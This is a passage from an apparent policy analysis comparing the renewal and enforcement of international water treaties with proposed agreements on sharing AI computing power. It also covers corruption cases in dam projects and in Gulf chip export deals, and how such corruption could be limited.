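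If India keeps releasing water after the Ganges treaty expires, Bangladesh may receive as much in January 2027 as it did in January 2026. Lowy Institute's *Ganges treaty expiry tests a fragile bilateral relationship* points out that the expiry does not automatically entitle India to stop the flow. But India could reduce the flow without breaking the formula while Bangladesh was asking it for a new treaty. A recipient of chips would be in the same position if its agreement ended and the supplier kept shipping out of goodwill.

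Renewal may also need the consent of people who were not involved in the original agreement. Under India's constitution, states are responsible for water, and in 2011 West Bengal's chief minister blocked a draft agreement with Bangladesh on another river, the Teesta. One party now governs both West Bengal and India, but South Asian Voices expects the state to oppose anything that threatens the port. Bangladesh has approved its own barrage downstream, at a cost of $2.8 billion, according to The Straits Times' *Bangladesh presses India before Ganges water treaty expires* (2026). The barrage would store water for the dry season but would still depend on what India lets through.

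### The Columbia: long notice and one automatic change

The Columbia River Treaty continues until either country ends it, which requires ten years' notice and could not take effect before September 2024. Only the flood control arrangement was due to change that year, although OPB's *Canadian leaders hope trade negotiations won’t derail Columbia River Treaty* (2025) reported that the treaty would have expired. The American payments of the 1960s bought planned flood storage in Canada for only sixty years. From 16 September 2024, when a flood threatened, the Americans would have to use their own reservoirs before asking Canada for help, and pay Canada's costs each time.

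This gave both countries a reason to negotiate. The United States faced the loss of its planned flood storage, and Canada knew that American utilities wanted to cut its share of the power. The talks began in 2018 and produced an agreement in principle in July 2024, two months before the change. The Province of B.C. describes its main terms:

- Canada would set aside 3.6 million acre-feet of storage for flood control, down from 8.95 million.
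- The United States would pay $37.6 million a year for this until 2044, adjusted for inflation, and $16.6 million a year for other benefits such as irrigation and navigation.
- Canada could withdraw up to 5 million of the 15.5 million acre-feet that it operates for power, and use that storage for its own purposes.
- Canada would release 1 million acre-feet a year to help salmon, and half a million more in dry years.

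The agreement in principle is not legally binding, so the two governments exchanged notes later in 2024 to avoid a gap. The notes brought in the new flood storage and the $37.6 million payments for three years under the old treaty. The $16.6 million has to wait for the new treaty.

In March 2025 the Trump administration paused the negotiations as part of a broad review of its international engagements (Global News, 2025). British Columbia's energy minister, Adrian Dix, stressed the Americans had not formally suspended the talks, according to My Kootenay Now's *Canadians remain ready for United States’ return to Columbia River Treaty negotiations*. The pause came during a trade dispute in which President Trump threatened Canada with tariffs and spoke of annexing it. Dix said Canada would not use the treaty as a bargaining chip.

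The pause did much less harm than the dispute over the Ganges. The old treaty stays in force until a new one replaces it, so the dams kept running on agreed terms and Canada kept its share of the power. Leaving also requires ten years' notice, so a threat to leave carried fairly little weight in a quarrel about that year's tariffs. The interim flood arrangement is less secure because it expires in 2027. Unless the two countries extend it or finish the new treaty, the United States will then have to request help for each flood.

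### Itaipu: a review after fifty years

Paraguay cannot use all of its half of Itaipu's power, and the 1973 treaty gives each country the right to buy what the other does not need. In practice, Paraguay can sell its surplus only to Brazil. Annex C sets the price of power to cover the costs of the company that runs the dam. For decades, those costs were largely debt from building it. The treaty allowed the annex to be reviewed after fifty years, in August 2023, taking account of how much of the debt the company had paid off.

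When the review of the Itaipu treaty's financial annex began, the dam company had repaid all its debt, so the sum in dispute was at its largest. The two countries could lower the price of power, which Brazil wanted for its consumers, or share the money that used to go to creditors, which suited Paraguay better. The annex has no formula for dividing that money. It stays in force while the two governments negotiate, but they must agree on a tariff, and in early 2024 they could not.

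In May 2024 Brazil and Paraguay settled on a tariff of $19.28 a month for each kilowatt of contracted capacity from the Itaipu dam, up from $16.71 in 2023. The tariff covered 2024 to 2026, and the Brazilian side of the dam's operating company used its own funds to spare Brazilian consumers the increase. The governments also promised to finish revising the treaty's financial annex by the end of 2024, but missed that deadline.

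On 31 March 2025 the Brazilian news site UOL reported that Brazil's intelligence agency had hacked Paraguayan officials' computers to learn their position on the tariff. Brazil's foreign ministry replied that the previous government had authorised the operation in June 2022, and that the current one had stopped it in March 2023 after learning of it. Paraguay recalled its ambassador for consultations and suspended the talks on the annex. The two countries agreed to return to the talks in November 2025, after Brazil gave an explanation. The 2024 tariff ends on 31 December 2026, so negotiators in 2026 had to agree on a tariff for 2027 as well as a lasting annex.

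Through all of this the turbines kept running and both countries received power, because neither could withdraw its half of the dam. The spying damaged the negotiation more than the supply. Spying would be easier in a compute agreement, because the supplier's companies may run the cloud services that the recipient's ministries use. A recipient should keep its negotiating papers on machines that the supplier does not operate.

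### The 1944 treaty: amendment by minutes

The United States and Mexico almost never amend the text of their 1944 treaty. Instead, the two engineers on their joint commission, one from each country, record new decisions in documents called minutes. Under Article 25, a minute counts as approved if neither government objects within thirty days, except where the treaty calls for specific approval. In practice, both governments expressly approve the important minutes. Bangladesh says its own joint commission with India lacks this kind of power.

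Minute 242 settled a serious dispute in 1973. Under the treaty, Mexico was entitled to a quantity of Colorado River water, but there was no standard for its quality, and salty drainage from Arizona farms was ruining crops around Mexicali. The two countries agreed that the water Mexico receives could be saltier than the water reaching Imperial Dam, the last large American diversion, by no more than about 115 parts per million, give or take 30. If the whole river grows saltier, the permitted salinity of Mexico's water rises too, and the United States remains responsible only for the salt it adds below the dam.

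Later minutes have end dates. Minute 319, signed in 2012, ran for five years. It reduced Mexico's deliveries when Lake Mead, the main American reservoir, fell below set levels, and let Mexico store water there. Minute 323 extended and improved these terms in 2017. Mexico's first reduction under it, in 2022, was 80,000 acre-feet, about 5% of its normal entitlement. Since farmers and cities knew the levels in advance, nobody had to argue during a drought about whether it was "extraordinary".

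Minute 323 expires on 31 December 2026. Without a successor, the 1944 treaty's fixed 1.5 million acre-feet and its undefined drought clause apply again. Neither country would want that, but Mexico would still have a treaty, unlike Bangladesh, whose Ganges treaty with India expires on 12 December.

Minutes cannot make up for a lack of political will. Minute 331, of November 2024, gave Mexico more ways to deliver Rio Grande water, but Mexico had delivered barely half of what it owed when its delivery cycle ended in October 2025.

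### What happens when talks fail

| Treaty | How the terms change | If the two sides cannot agree | Who is under more pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ganges | Reviews every five years; renewal by consent after thirty | After a failed review, Bangladesh gets at least 90% of its share; after a failed renewal, the formula ends | Bangladesh |
| Columbia | A new treaty; flood control changed by itself in 2024 | The rest of the treaty continues | The United States over floods, Canada over power |
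| Itaipu | Review of the financial annex after fifty years | The annex continues, but the tariff needs agreement | Both |
| 1944 treaty | Minutes, some with end dates | The 1944 terms apply again | Whoever gained more from the minute |

The last two columns explain most of the difference between these cases. India can leave letters unanswered because it loses little if the treaty lapses. A negotiator who gains from delay will probably delay, so the rule for what happens when talks fail matters as much as the schedule for holding them.

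### Why a fixed compute limit goes out of date

River states have had decades to adjust. The Columbia talks took six years to reach an agreement in principle. At the rate Egan reports, the compute needed to train a model of a given capability would fall 512-fold in six years.

The cost of running a model has fallen even faster. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year, which compounds to 169-fold over two years and about 2,200-fold over three. In one example, the cost per question on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents to 0.04 cents in under eighteen months.

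A compute agreement may need both figures, because they measure different things. Egan's figure matters for limits on training. Suppose a treaty requires safety tests for any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the threshold in European Union law. Two years later, a developer could train an equally capable model with an eighth of that, 1.25 × 10<sup>24</sup>, and would not have to test it. Epoch AI's figure matters for limits on use. An allowance that paid for a million answers a day of a given quality would pay for 169 million two years later. The output of a fixed set of old chips would grow less, because some of the saving probably comes from newer chips and lower prices.

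A fixed allowance of computing power can displease both sides at once, which rarely happens on a river, where the water one state loses in a drought usually goes to the other. Suppose a recipient's allowance covers a tenth of the cost of a frontier training run. If that cost grows 2 to 3.5 times a year, as Woodward and Rogoyski report, the allowance covers between 0.8% and 2.5% two years later. The recipient feels cheated because it has fallen behind the frontier, while the supplier worries because the same chips can now train a far more capable model than it had in mind when it signed.

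Companies also design products around fixed limits. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of AI chips to China, using a threshold based partly on how fast chips exchange data with one another. Nvidia soon sold the A800 and H800, versions of its chips with connections slow enough to fall below the threshold. The Commerce Department rewrote the threshold a year later, which it could do alone. Two governments that needed a new treaty, approved by their parliaments, would have taken much longer.

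### Limits that adjust themselves

A treaty can tie a number to an index. The Columbia flood payments are tied to consumer prices, and the salinity limit for Mexico's water is tied to the salinity of the Colorado River. Before negotiators can choose an index for a compute limit, they have to decide what the limit is for.

If negotiators want to catch every model above a fixed level of danger, they have to lower the threshold as training becomes more efficient. At Egan's rate, a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations would fall to about 1.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> after four years. By then, many universities and small companies might be training models that large, and inspectors could not watch them all. If negotiators care only about the few most advanced models, they could set the threshold at perhaps a tenth of the largest known training run. The number of developers covered would then stay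 small, but the rules would no longer cover models that had caused alarm a few years earlier.

The same choice arises for a recipient's computing allowance. A percentage of the supplier's capacity keeps its value, but it also lets the recipient's absolute capability grow every year, so the recipient's safety commitments would have to grow too.

An index can also be wrong. If the compute needed halves every six months instead of eight, a threshold that falls at Egan's rate will be twice as high as it should be after two years and four times as high after four. Nobody revised the Ganges flow table in thirty years, and the Columbia formula came to differ greatly from how engineers ran the river. An index therefore allows more time between revisions but doesn't replace them. The two states could have a joint body measure training efficiency each year and publish the result.

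A trigger can bring a review forward when an index moves too far. South Asian Voices suggests that the next Ganges treaty include a trigger for verified changes upstream on the Brahmaputra, where China is building a very large dam. A compute agreement could require a review whenever the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen tenfold since the last review, which would be about every eleven months at the rate Epoch AI reports.

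### Technical annexes

Negotiators can put the technical details in an annex that officials may change, and the main promises in a text that only the governments can change. The annex to a compute agreement might contain the training threshold, the list of covered chips, the tests a model must take and the method for counting chip-hours. The main text would contain the duty to test, the recipient's right to a share of the computing power and the grounds for suspension.

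Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can change the 10<sup>25</sup> threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, and the change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within a few months. Silence counts as consent, as it does under the thirty-day rule for minutes, so a busy ministry does not block an update by neglecting it. Two rival states would probably want a narrower power, perhaps one that lets officials change a threshold by at most a factor of ten.

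A supplier could easily pass off a new demand as a technical change, such as a test that only its own companies can run or a reporting form that requires the recipient's customer list. The agreement could let either side move a proposed change from the annex procedure to full negotiation, with the old annex staying in force in the meantime. That would slow some useful updates, but it would stop the supplier from using technical changes to rewrite the bargain.

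### Sunset dates and automatic continuation

A sunset date ends a term unless the parties renew it. This makes signing easier, because a government will accept a bad term more readily for five years than for thirty. Wolf and Newton think India and Bangladesh may have reached their 1977 agreement sooner because it was short and set no precedent. But they also conclude that a temporary agreement needs a way to stay in force until a longer one is ready, since each Ganges agreement caused trouble when it lapsed.

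The 1944 treaty on the Colorado River stays in force when the minutes that supplement it expire. A compute agreement could copy this arrangement. A permanent core would guarantee the recipient a minimum supply of computing power in return for basic safeguards, and more generous terms would be added for two or three years at a time. If talks on the added terms failed, both sides would fall back to the core.

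Automatic continuation keeps the old terms in force while talks go on. This protects the weaker side, but it also rewards whichever side prefers the old terms. The Ganges treaty's rule for failed reviews instead favored India, which could keep up to a tenth of Bangladesh's share until the two reached agreement, so it gained from delay. A better rule would make both sides lose something while talks are overdue, so that both want to finish. For example, the recipient could get 90% of its computing time while the supplier still had to pay for the other tenth, which would go to a neutral research body.

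Safety terms need a separate rule. If a training limit has become too loose, continuing it automatically leaves a gap that grows for as long as the talks last. Compute could still be supplied on the existing terms during the talks, while the training limit kept following its index.

### Easy revision and hold-up, rigid terms and walkout

If terms are easy to reopen, the stronger side can reopen them after the other has invested. In the earlier example of hold-up, the supplier could double its demands from 4 to 8 a year once the recipient had built around American chips. An agreement that reopened every term each year would let it do so at the first review. If the agreement limited any increase to 10% a year, the supplier would need more than seven years to double its demands. By then, the recipient would probably have replaced its first chips and could choose another supplier.

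Rigid terms fail in a different way, by driving the recipient away when a rival makes a better offer. In the same model, the recipient will leave if a rival raises its offer from 5 a year to 6 and compliance still costs the recipient 4. If the two sides could cut that cost to 3, the recipient would stay as long as it valued next year's gains at least 75% as much as this year's. If the supplier's benefit from the safety work fell in proportion, from 8 to 6, it would still gain 3 a year after paying its cost of 3, so both sides would lose if they kept the old terms and the recipient left.

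The Columbia treaty required ten years' notice to withdraw and scheduled a single change for a known date, and both countries began negotiating before that date. Ten years' notice is too long for an agreement on computing power, because even two years would let a developer train a model several times more efficiently than the agreement had assumed. One year might be a reasonable compromise for ordinary withdrawal, provided that the recipient's existing computing time and the training limits both continued during the notice period.

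Notice periods and caps protect a recipient only while the supplier respects them. An American administration could pause shipments by regulation as quickly as it paused the Columbia talks. Canada could wait out that pause because its dams were in Canada. A recipient that rents all its computing time from the supplier would have much less to bargain with during a pause, so it would need the reserve and the deposit in place before the first review.

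## How does corruption enter large cross-border projects, and what limits it?

Deposits, notice periods and scheduled reviews protect a state only if the officials who apply them act in their country's interest. A bribed official can give a contract to the wrong company, or excuse a recipient from a safety condition, while the agreement still appears to work. The best-documented case on the rivers compared here comes from Lesotho, where prosecutors traced payments from foreign engineering companies to the head of the water project.

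### The Lesotho bribes

The 1986 treaty made one body, the Lesotho Highlands Development Authority, responsible for building and running the whole project inside Lesotho, according to the African Development Bank's *RAP Summary for Lesotho Highland Water Project II*. Masupha Sole was the authority's chief executive. In 1993 Lesotho elected a civilian government, which commissioned an audit of the project's public bodies, according to Hunger Notes' *The Lesotho Highlands Water Project* (2004). Ernst & Young's audit led to Sole's dismissal. A civil suit against him then revealed that he had Swiss bank accounts. Lesotho asked the Swiss authorities for the records and found very large payments from contractors and consultants on the project.

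Guido Penzhorn, the South African barrister who led the prosecutions, explained the method to the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee in July 2004. As Penzhorn (2004), in *Comments on the Current Lesotho Bribery Prosecutions*, describes it, the money usually moved in four steps:

1. An intermediary opened a Swiss account for Sole. The one who opened his first accounts was acting for French contractors.
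2. A company signed a "representative agreement" with an agent, whose fee depended on the company winning its contract.
3. The company paid the agent out of its earnings from the project.
4. The agent passed some or all of the money to Sole.

Penzhorn concluded that the companies had probably started the corruption, because the accounts and agreements came before the payments. He rejected the view that bribery in such projects is an "African problem".

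The trial judge in Sole's case was suspicious of the agents' fees. An agent can honestly promise to do work, but not that a particular company will win when many are bidding at undisclosed prices. None of the companies produced invoices, letters or memos to show that an agent had done real work. Sole refused to talk, even when prosecutors suggested that doing so could shorten his sentence, so they relied on an inference from the bank records. A company wanted a contract, Sole could influence the award, and the two had no other relationship that would explain the money.

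| Defendant | Role | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Masupha Sole | Chief executive | Convicted in 2002; 15 years in prison after appeal |
| Acres International (Canada) | Consulting engineers | Convicted in 2002; fined R15 million after appeal |
| Lahmeyer International (Germany) | Consulting engineers | Convicted in 2003; fined R12 million after appeal |
| Du Plooy | Agent for Impregilo of Italy | Pleaded guilty in 2003; fined R500,000, with a suspended prison sentence |
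| Schneider Electric, formerly Spie Batignolles (France) | Tunnel builder | Pleaded guilty in 2004; fined R10 million |

The fines total R37.5 million, about $6 million at the exchange rate of the time. When the case became public in 1999, Transparency International, an anti-corruption group, put the project's cost at R10 billion and the alleged bribes at R12 million over ten years. On those figures, the alleged bribes were about 0.1% of the cost and the fines less than 0.4%. In July 2004 Acres still owed a large part of its fine, and Lesotho's courts could not normally enforce a criminal fine in Canada. After his release, Sole returned to a senior post connected with the project.

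### Rising costs are weak evidence of bribery

The project's second phase, built around the Polihali Dam, has become much more expensive. The Democratic Alliance, a party in South Africa's governing coalition, says the budget rose from 8 billion maloti in 2008 to 53 billion, with 11 billion of the increase coming in a single year. Newsday's *Polihali's M53 billion budget sparks firestorm* reports that the party alleges "financial mismanagement" and wants the Auditor General to investigate, while the authority accuses the party of misleading the public. The authority once put the cost at 17 billion and completion in 2023, according to the legal news service Out-Law. By July 2025 it had spent about 18 billion of the 53 billion, according to its spokesperson, quoted in *Lesotho's giant dam takes shape* (Mokhethi, 2025). The dam is now expected to be finished in 2029, according to Water Power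 Magazine.

Inflation explains only part of the increase. At 6% a year, 8 billion maloti in 2008 would have become about 21.5 billion by 2025, so the budget would still have grown about two and a half times in real terms. That is a reason to investigate how officials planned and managed the work. But a finding of mismanagement would not establish bribery, which requires evidence that someone paid an official. Bribery can also occur on a project that works, as it did in Lesotho's first phase, which supplied water and royalties.

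Large dams often cost more than planned. In *Should We Build More Large Dams?* (2014), Ansar, Flyvbjerg and colleagues compared forecast and actual costs for 245 dams built between 1934 and 2007. Three quarters had overruns. After inflation, the average overrun was 96% but the median was 27%, because a minority of projects had very large overruns. The hydropower industry objected that the sample overrepresented old and unusual projects. Awojobi and Jenkins (2015) examined 58 dams financed by the World Bank and found an average overrun of about 27%. They concluded that the dams' combined benefits had still far exceeded their costs.

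Neither study measured bribery. Flyvbjerg has argued elsewhere that planners often deliberately underestimate costs to win approval, which is dishonest but doesn't require bribery. Since most dams exceed their budgets, an overrun does little to distinguish corrupt projects from badly planned ones.

Brazil and Paraguay built the Itaipu dam in the 1970s and 1980s, when both were military dictatorships. Ansar and colleagues put its cost overrun at 240%. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Paraguay* (2019) describes allegations of billions of dollars in kickbacks during construction, the murder of an ambassador and the mass eviction of indigenous communities. An overrun of that size could have hidden large kickbacks, but it does not prove that anyone paid them.

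### The secret Itaipu deal of 2019

On 24 May 2019 Brazil and Paraguay signed a secret agreement on how much Itaipu power Paraguay would contract for until 2022. The deal would have cost ANDE, Paraguay's state power company, an estimated $250 million extra, according to World Politics Review's *A Secret Energy Deal With Brazil Plunges Paraguay Into Crisis*. In 2009 Brazil had agreed to take steps that would let ANDE sell power directly to private Brazilian companies. Water Politics' *Brazil and Paraguay* (2019) reports that the 2019 negotiators removed a clause that would have required those companies to bid for the power.

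ANDE's head, Pedro Ferreira, refused to sign the deal. He resigned in late July and made it public, calling it "high treason". He and the foreign minister, who also resigned, told prosecutors about a "parallel negotiation" to sell power exclusively to one Brazilian company, Léros. According to AS/COA, an American policy organisation, Ferreira warned that an exclusive contract would bring Paraguay a scandal like Lava Jato, the vast bribery case involving Brazil's state oil company. The anti-corruption minister also resigned.

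President Mario Abdo Benítez defended the agreement as a correction that reflected Paraguay's actual power use and would strengthen its position in the coming review of the treaty's financial annex. Americas Quarterly reports that opposition parties began gathering votes to impeach him. The two governments cancelled the deal on 1 August. *Brazil agrees to review secret Itaipu deal* (MercoPress, 2019) reports that Brazil's president, Jair Bolsonaro, said he was open to reviewing the price of Itaipu's power.

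The accusations are not equally well supported. The agreement's own terms created the extra cost. The claim about Léros came from officials who had just fallen out with the president, and a private buyer's interest in cheap power is not proof of a bribe. But Paraguayans would have paid for the deal through higher electricity prices whether or not anyone took money. The deal was secret for two months and ended about a week after it became public.

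### Do compute deals have the same weaknesses?

Four features made the dam projects vulnerable, and compute deals share them to different degrees.

| Weakness | Dam projects | Compute deals |
|---|---|---|
| One gatekeeper | A single authority ran the project in Lesotho | The US Commerce Department decides who may receive chips |
| Very large contracts | About R10 billion for Lesotho's first phase | Over $1 billion for G42's 35,000 chips |
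| Secrecy | Lesotho's project began while South Africa was under sanctions; dictatorships built Itaipu | The United States never published G42's security requirements |
| Losses to outsiders | Villagers lost land, and consumers faced higher bills | People in any country could suffer from a stolen or untested model |

In Lesotho, companies needed the favour of one man. The American process for approving chip exports has some protection against a single corrupt decision-maker, because the Commerce Secretary has to consult two other senior officials about the UAE's approved list, and members of Congress have challenged chip sales. But the Secretary and those two officials all answer to the same president, so consultation protects less well against improper influence at the top.

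Secrecy is harder to criticise in a chip deal than on a dam because governments have good reasons to hide how a data centre guards model weights. But the same classification can hide a weak condition in the agreement or a favour to one company. Global Policy Forum published an argument that the Lesotho project was founded on rule-breaking because it began as a way around sanctions on apartheid South Africa, and that this helped create conditions in which bribery could occur.

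Corruption in dam projects and compute deals differs most in what the person paying the bribe wants. A dam contractor wants public money, which is handed out by officials of the state buying the dam. A chip buyer pays the seller's price and wants the supplier state's permission to buy. The officials most worth bribing in a compute deal therefore work for the supplier state, where a licence can be worth a great deal without costing the treasury anything.

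### The Emirati stake in World Liberty Financial

Four days before President Trump's inauguration in January 2025, representatives of Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan agreed to buy 49% of World Liberty Financial for $500 million. World Liberty is a cryptocurrency company whose co-founders include Trump's three sons and two sons of Steve Witkoff, who became Trump's envoy to the Middle East. Sheikh Tahnoon is the UAE's national security adviser, a brother of its president and the chairman of G42. *How a ‘spy sheikh’ bought 49% of the Trump family’s flagship crypto* (Weiss, 2026) reports that the two men who signed for him also held top positions at G42. The Wall Street Journal revealed the deal on 31 January 2026, and a World Liberty spokesperson then confirmed it to Weiss.

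By then, the Commerce Department had withdrawn the AI Diffusion Rule and approved 35,000 chips for G42. MGX, another Emirati firm that Sheikh Tahnoon controls, had also used World Liberty's digital dollar, USD1, to invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance.

World Liberty says any link between the stake and the chip decisions is "100% false". The White House says the president's assets are in a trust managed by his children and that he has no conflicts of interest. The president's counsel said Witkoff follows government ethics rules and stays out of official matters that could affect his finances. A person close to Witkoff said Witkoff was briefed on the G42 negotiations but took no part in them, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump family crypto firm sold major stake to UAE investment firm* (2026).

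*American National Security for Sale*, by the Senate Banking Committee's Democratic staff, cites press reports of upfront payments of at least $187 million to Trump family entities and $31 million to the Witkoff family. The staff list ten policy steps that favoured the UAE and write that these "raise the possibility" of a pay-to-play scheme, but they offer no document or witness that connects a payment to a decision. In June 2026 five senior Democrats wrote to Republican committee chairs to ask for hearings at which officials would testify under oath about what they knew and when (Senate Banking Democrats, 2026).

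The sequence of events is suggestive, but the UAE was not the only country to benefit. Withdrawing the Diffusion Rule lifted import ceilings for dozens of countries, and Saudi Arabia's Humain received the same allowance as G42. Saudi Arabia is an imperfect comparison, because the state fund that owns Humain had invested $2 billion in a firm run by Trump's son-in-law, Jared Kushner. The July 2026 rule then favoured the UAE alone, for stated military and commercial reasons. Robert Weissman, an advocate who criticises the stake, conceded to Good Morning America that the president might have made the same chip decision without the money.

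Penzhorn's inference from the Lesotho bank records doesn't settle this case either, because Sheikh Tahnoon's company received shares, whereas Sole's payers couldn't show that they had bought anything from him. Lesotho's Court of Appeal asked, among other things, whether an agent's pay was in proportion to the services delivered. Similarly, we can ask whether the shares were worth the price. Paying $500 million for 49% values World Liberty at about $1 billion. At its launch, the company's only product was a cryptocurrency token, which it sold for $550 million. The Senate staff consider the terms unusually favourable to the Trump family, but an independent valuation from January 2025 would be better evidence.

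The Foreign Emoluments Clause of the US Constitution bars the president from accepting gains from foreign governments unless Congress consents, and it would not require proof of influence. CREW, a watchdog group that sued Trump under the clause in his first term, accuses him of violating it again. Its *Donald Trump's violations of the Constitution's Emoluments Clauses* (2026) recounts how the Supreme Court dismissed the earlier cases as moot once he had left office, without deciding what the clause means. A court hearing a new case might also have to decide whether an investment company backed by a royal official counts as a foreign government.

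The inquiries continue. Representative Ro Khanna opened one in February 2026. In August, The Block's *UAE ‘spy sheikh’ takes 49% stake in Trump family’s bank venture* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report of a second stake, in the family's bank venture. In October, a shareholder of Circle, a rival issuer of digital dollars, sued, alleging that Trump and World Liberty had profited illegally from the UAE deals. World Liberty says it follows all US laws (Henderson (2026), in *Trump Crypto Lawsuit Targets $2B in UAE Deals*). On 26 November, International Business Times UK's *Trump Family's $500 Million Crypto Deal Faces Fresh Questions* (2026) reported new questions about the deal's timing and new denials.

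Democrats will be able to compel testimony when they take control of Congress in January 2027. *House Democrat expands investigation into Donald Trump Jr.'s investment firm* (Swenson, 2026) reports that Jamie Raskin, the incoming chair of the House Judiciary Committee, has made bribery and financial corruption a priority, although the inquiry it describes concerns a different company. No court or congressional committee has yet found that the stake influenced a decision on chips.

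### An inflated bill and a bribed waiver

A bribe in a compute agreement could buy two kinds of favour. An official might approve an inflated bill for building a data centre, as can happen with a dam, or excuse the recipient of the computing power from a safety condition, such as an inspection or a limit on who may use the chips.

Penzhorn found that companies normally built the cost of a bribe into their mark-up. The inflated bill leaves evidence in the accounts, and an auditor with access to them knows to check the mark-up. The paying government and the losing bidders have reasons to complain. The loss is limited to the overcharge, and a court can order the company to repay it.

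A bribe to waive a safety condition may leave no trace in either state's accounts. The recipient saves the cost of the safety work, the official gets the bribe and the chip seller makes its sale, so nobody involved has a reason to report it. The people at risk may live in a third country and know nothing about the condition.

In the earlier example, safety measures that cut the yearly chance of a serious incident from 2% to 1% were worth 10 a year to the supplier. Padding a bill by 10 each year would cost as much on average as waiving the measures, but the padding would appear in every year's accounts. The chance of at least one incident in five years is about 10% without the measures and 5% if the recipient keeps them. So even if the measures were waived, an investigator who looked only at results would find nothing wrong after five years about 90% of the time. A refund could not reverse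 an incident that involved stolen model weights.

Governments also waive conditions for honest reasons, such as when a test is out of date or an ally needs help quickly. An agreement can make honest and corrupt waivers easier to tell apart by requiring a written reason, notice to the other parties and an expiry date. An official who had sold a waiver would then have to defend it again when it expired, perhaps to different colleagues.

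### How well the remedies have worked

The audit in Lesotho succeeded because a new government had ordered it and was willing to act on the results. Lesotho also needed evidence from abroad, and Penzhorn credits the quick Swiss response with keeping the case alive. Several companies changed their corporate structure at about the time the scandal broke, and he suspects they did so to avoid prosecution. The European Union's anti-fraud office helped him show that Spie Batignolles had survived its merger with Schneider Electric and could still face charges. A compute agreement could require each state to hand over bank and company records within a fixed period when a prosecutor or auditor in the other state asks for them.

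Criminal law in the companies' home countries did much less. The companies that Lesotho accused in 1999 came from countries that had recently signed a convention of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development that makes it a crime to bribe foreign officials. But Penzhorn told the senators that, apart from Switzerland and to some extent France, no overseas country had helped. An earlier EU team had largely cleared the European companies, including Lahmeyer and Spie Batignolles. At a meeting in 1999, officials from the World Bank and several governments promised to help with the costs, and a Bank official told Lesotho's attorney general that the Bank had "deep pockets", but none of the money arrived.

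A government can also stop enforcing its own bribery law. In February 2025 President Trump paused enforcement of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, the American law against bribing foreign officials, and the Justice Department resumed it in June under narrower guidelines. Even when enforced, such laws target companies that bribe abroad, so they offer little protection when a foreign government bribes an official of the state that controls the chips.

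Penzhorn thought the only real punishment for a company was debarment, which shuts it out of future contracts. Suppose a bribe of 5 wins a contract that earns 50, and the chance of conviction is one in ten. A fine of 15 then costs the company 1.5 on average, so the bribe still pays. If a conviction also costs the company 500 in future earnings, the average loss rises to 51.5, which is more than the contract earns, so the bribe no longer pays.

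The World Bank was slow to debar companies convicted of bribery. In July 2004, Senator Richard Lugar complained that three companies had been convicted and the Bank had blacklisted none of them (Khuzwayo 2004, *U.S. asks Lesotho bribe prosecutor to attend inquiry*). The Bank debarred Acres that month and Lahmeyer, for up to seven years, in November 2006, according to International Rivers' *Lesotho Water Project Corruption*. For some years, a company debarred by one development bank could still win work from another, a gap that the Canadian group Probe International (2004) criticised. Five development banks largely closed this gap in 2010 by agreeing to honour each other's longer debarments.

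Debarment would work unevenly in compute agreements. Supplier states could easily exclude a trading company or data-centre operator, since others would take its place. They would be much more reluctant to exclude Nvidia, because their own developers depend on its chips.

Open tendering did not prevent corruption in Lesotho, where an agent could sell confidential information to a bidder. It still makes favouritism harder, which may be why the removal of the bidding clause from the Itaipu deal caused alarm. A state that supplies compute could fix the number of chips for export and auction them among buyers that had already met the safety conditions. Officials would then have fewer decisions to take bribes for, but poorer states would need a reserved share of the chips.

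Publication worked quickly against the Itaipu deal, but it happened only because Ferreira gave up his job. The chip approvals came during the year that the World Liberty stake was secret. Senators Jack Reed and Andy Kim have asked for the names of the company's ultimate owners (Office of Senator Jack Reed, *Reed & Kim Demand Public Disclosure of World Liberty Financials’ Beneficial Owners*). A compute agreement could require officials who decide on access, and their close relatives, to declare payments and investments from the other state before any approval takes effect. The governments could publish these declarations with the safety conditions and withhold only details that would help thieves.

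The last remedy is to keep the people who negotiate a deal from certifying its safety, and the history of nuclear regulation provides some evidence for it. In 1974 the US Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted nuclear power and regulated it. Japan's nuclear regulator was still inside the ministry that promoted the industry when the Fukushima accident happened in 2011. A parliamentary inquiry concluded that the regulator had served the industry's interests, and Japan replaced it with an independent body in 2012.

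In the Gulf deals, the Commerce Department both pressed for Emirati investment and monitored the security conditions. A recipient can also gain influence over the standards. In February 2026, G42 announced its own "Assurance Compute Framework" for handling American chips, as part of Pax Silica. The Senate Democratic staff object that this puts G42 in a position to shape rules it would have to follow.

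An outside certifier also needs the right incentives. The Lesotho judge distrusted agents whose fee depended on winning the contract. A testing company that expects more work only if the recipient passes has a similar incentive to pass it. The two states could pay testers the same fee whether or not the recipient passes, from a fund that neither negotiating team controls.
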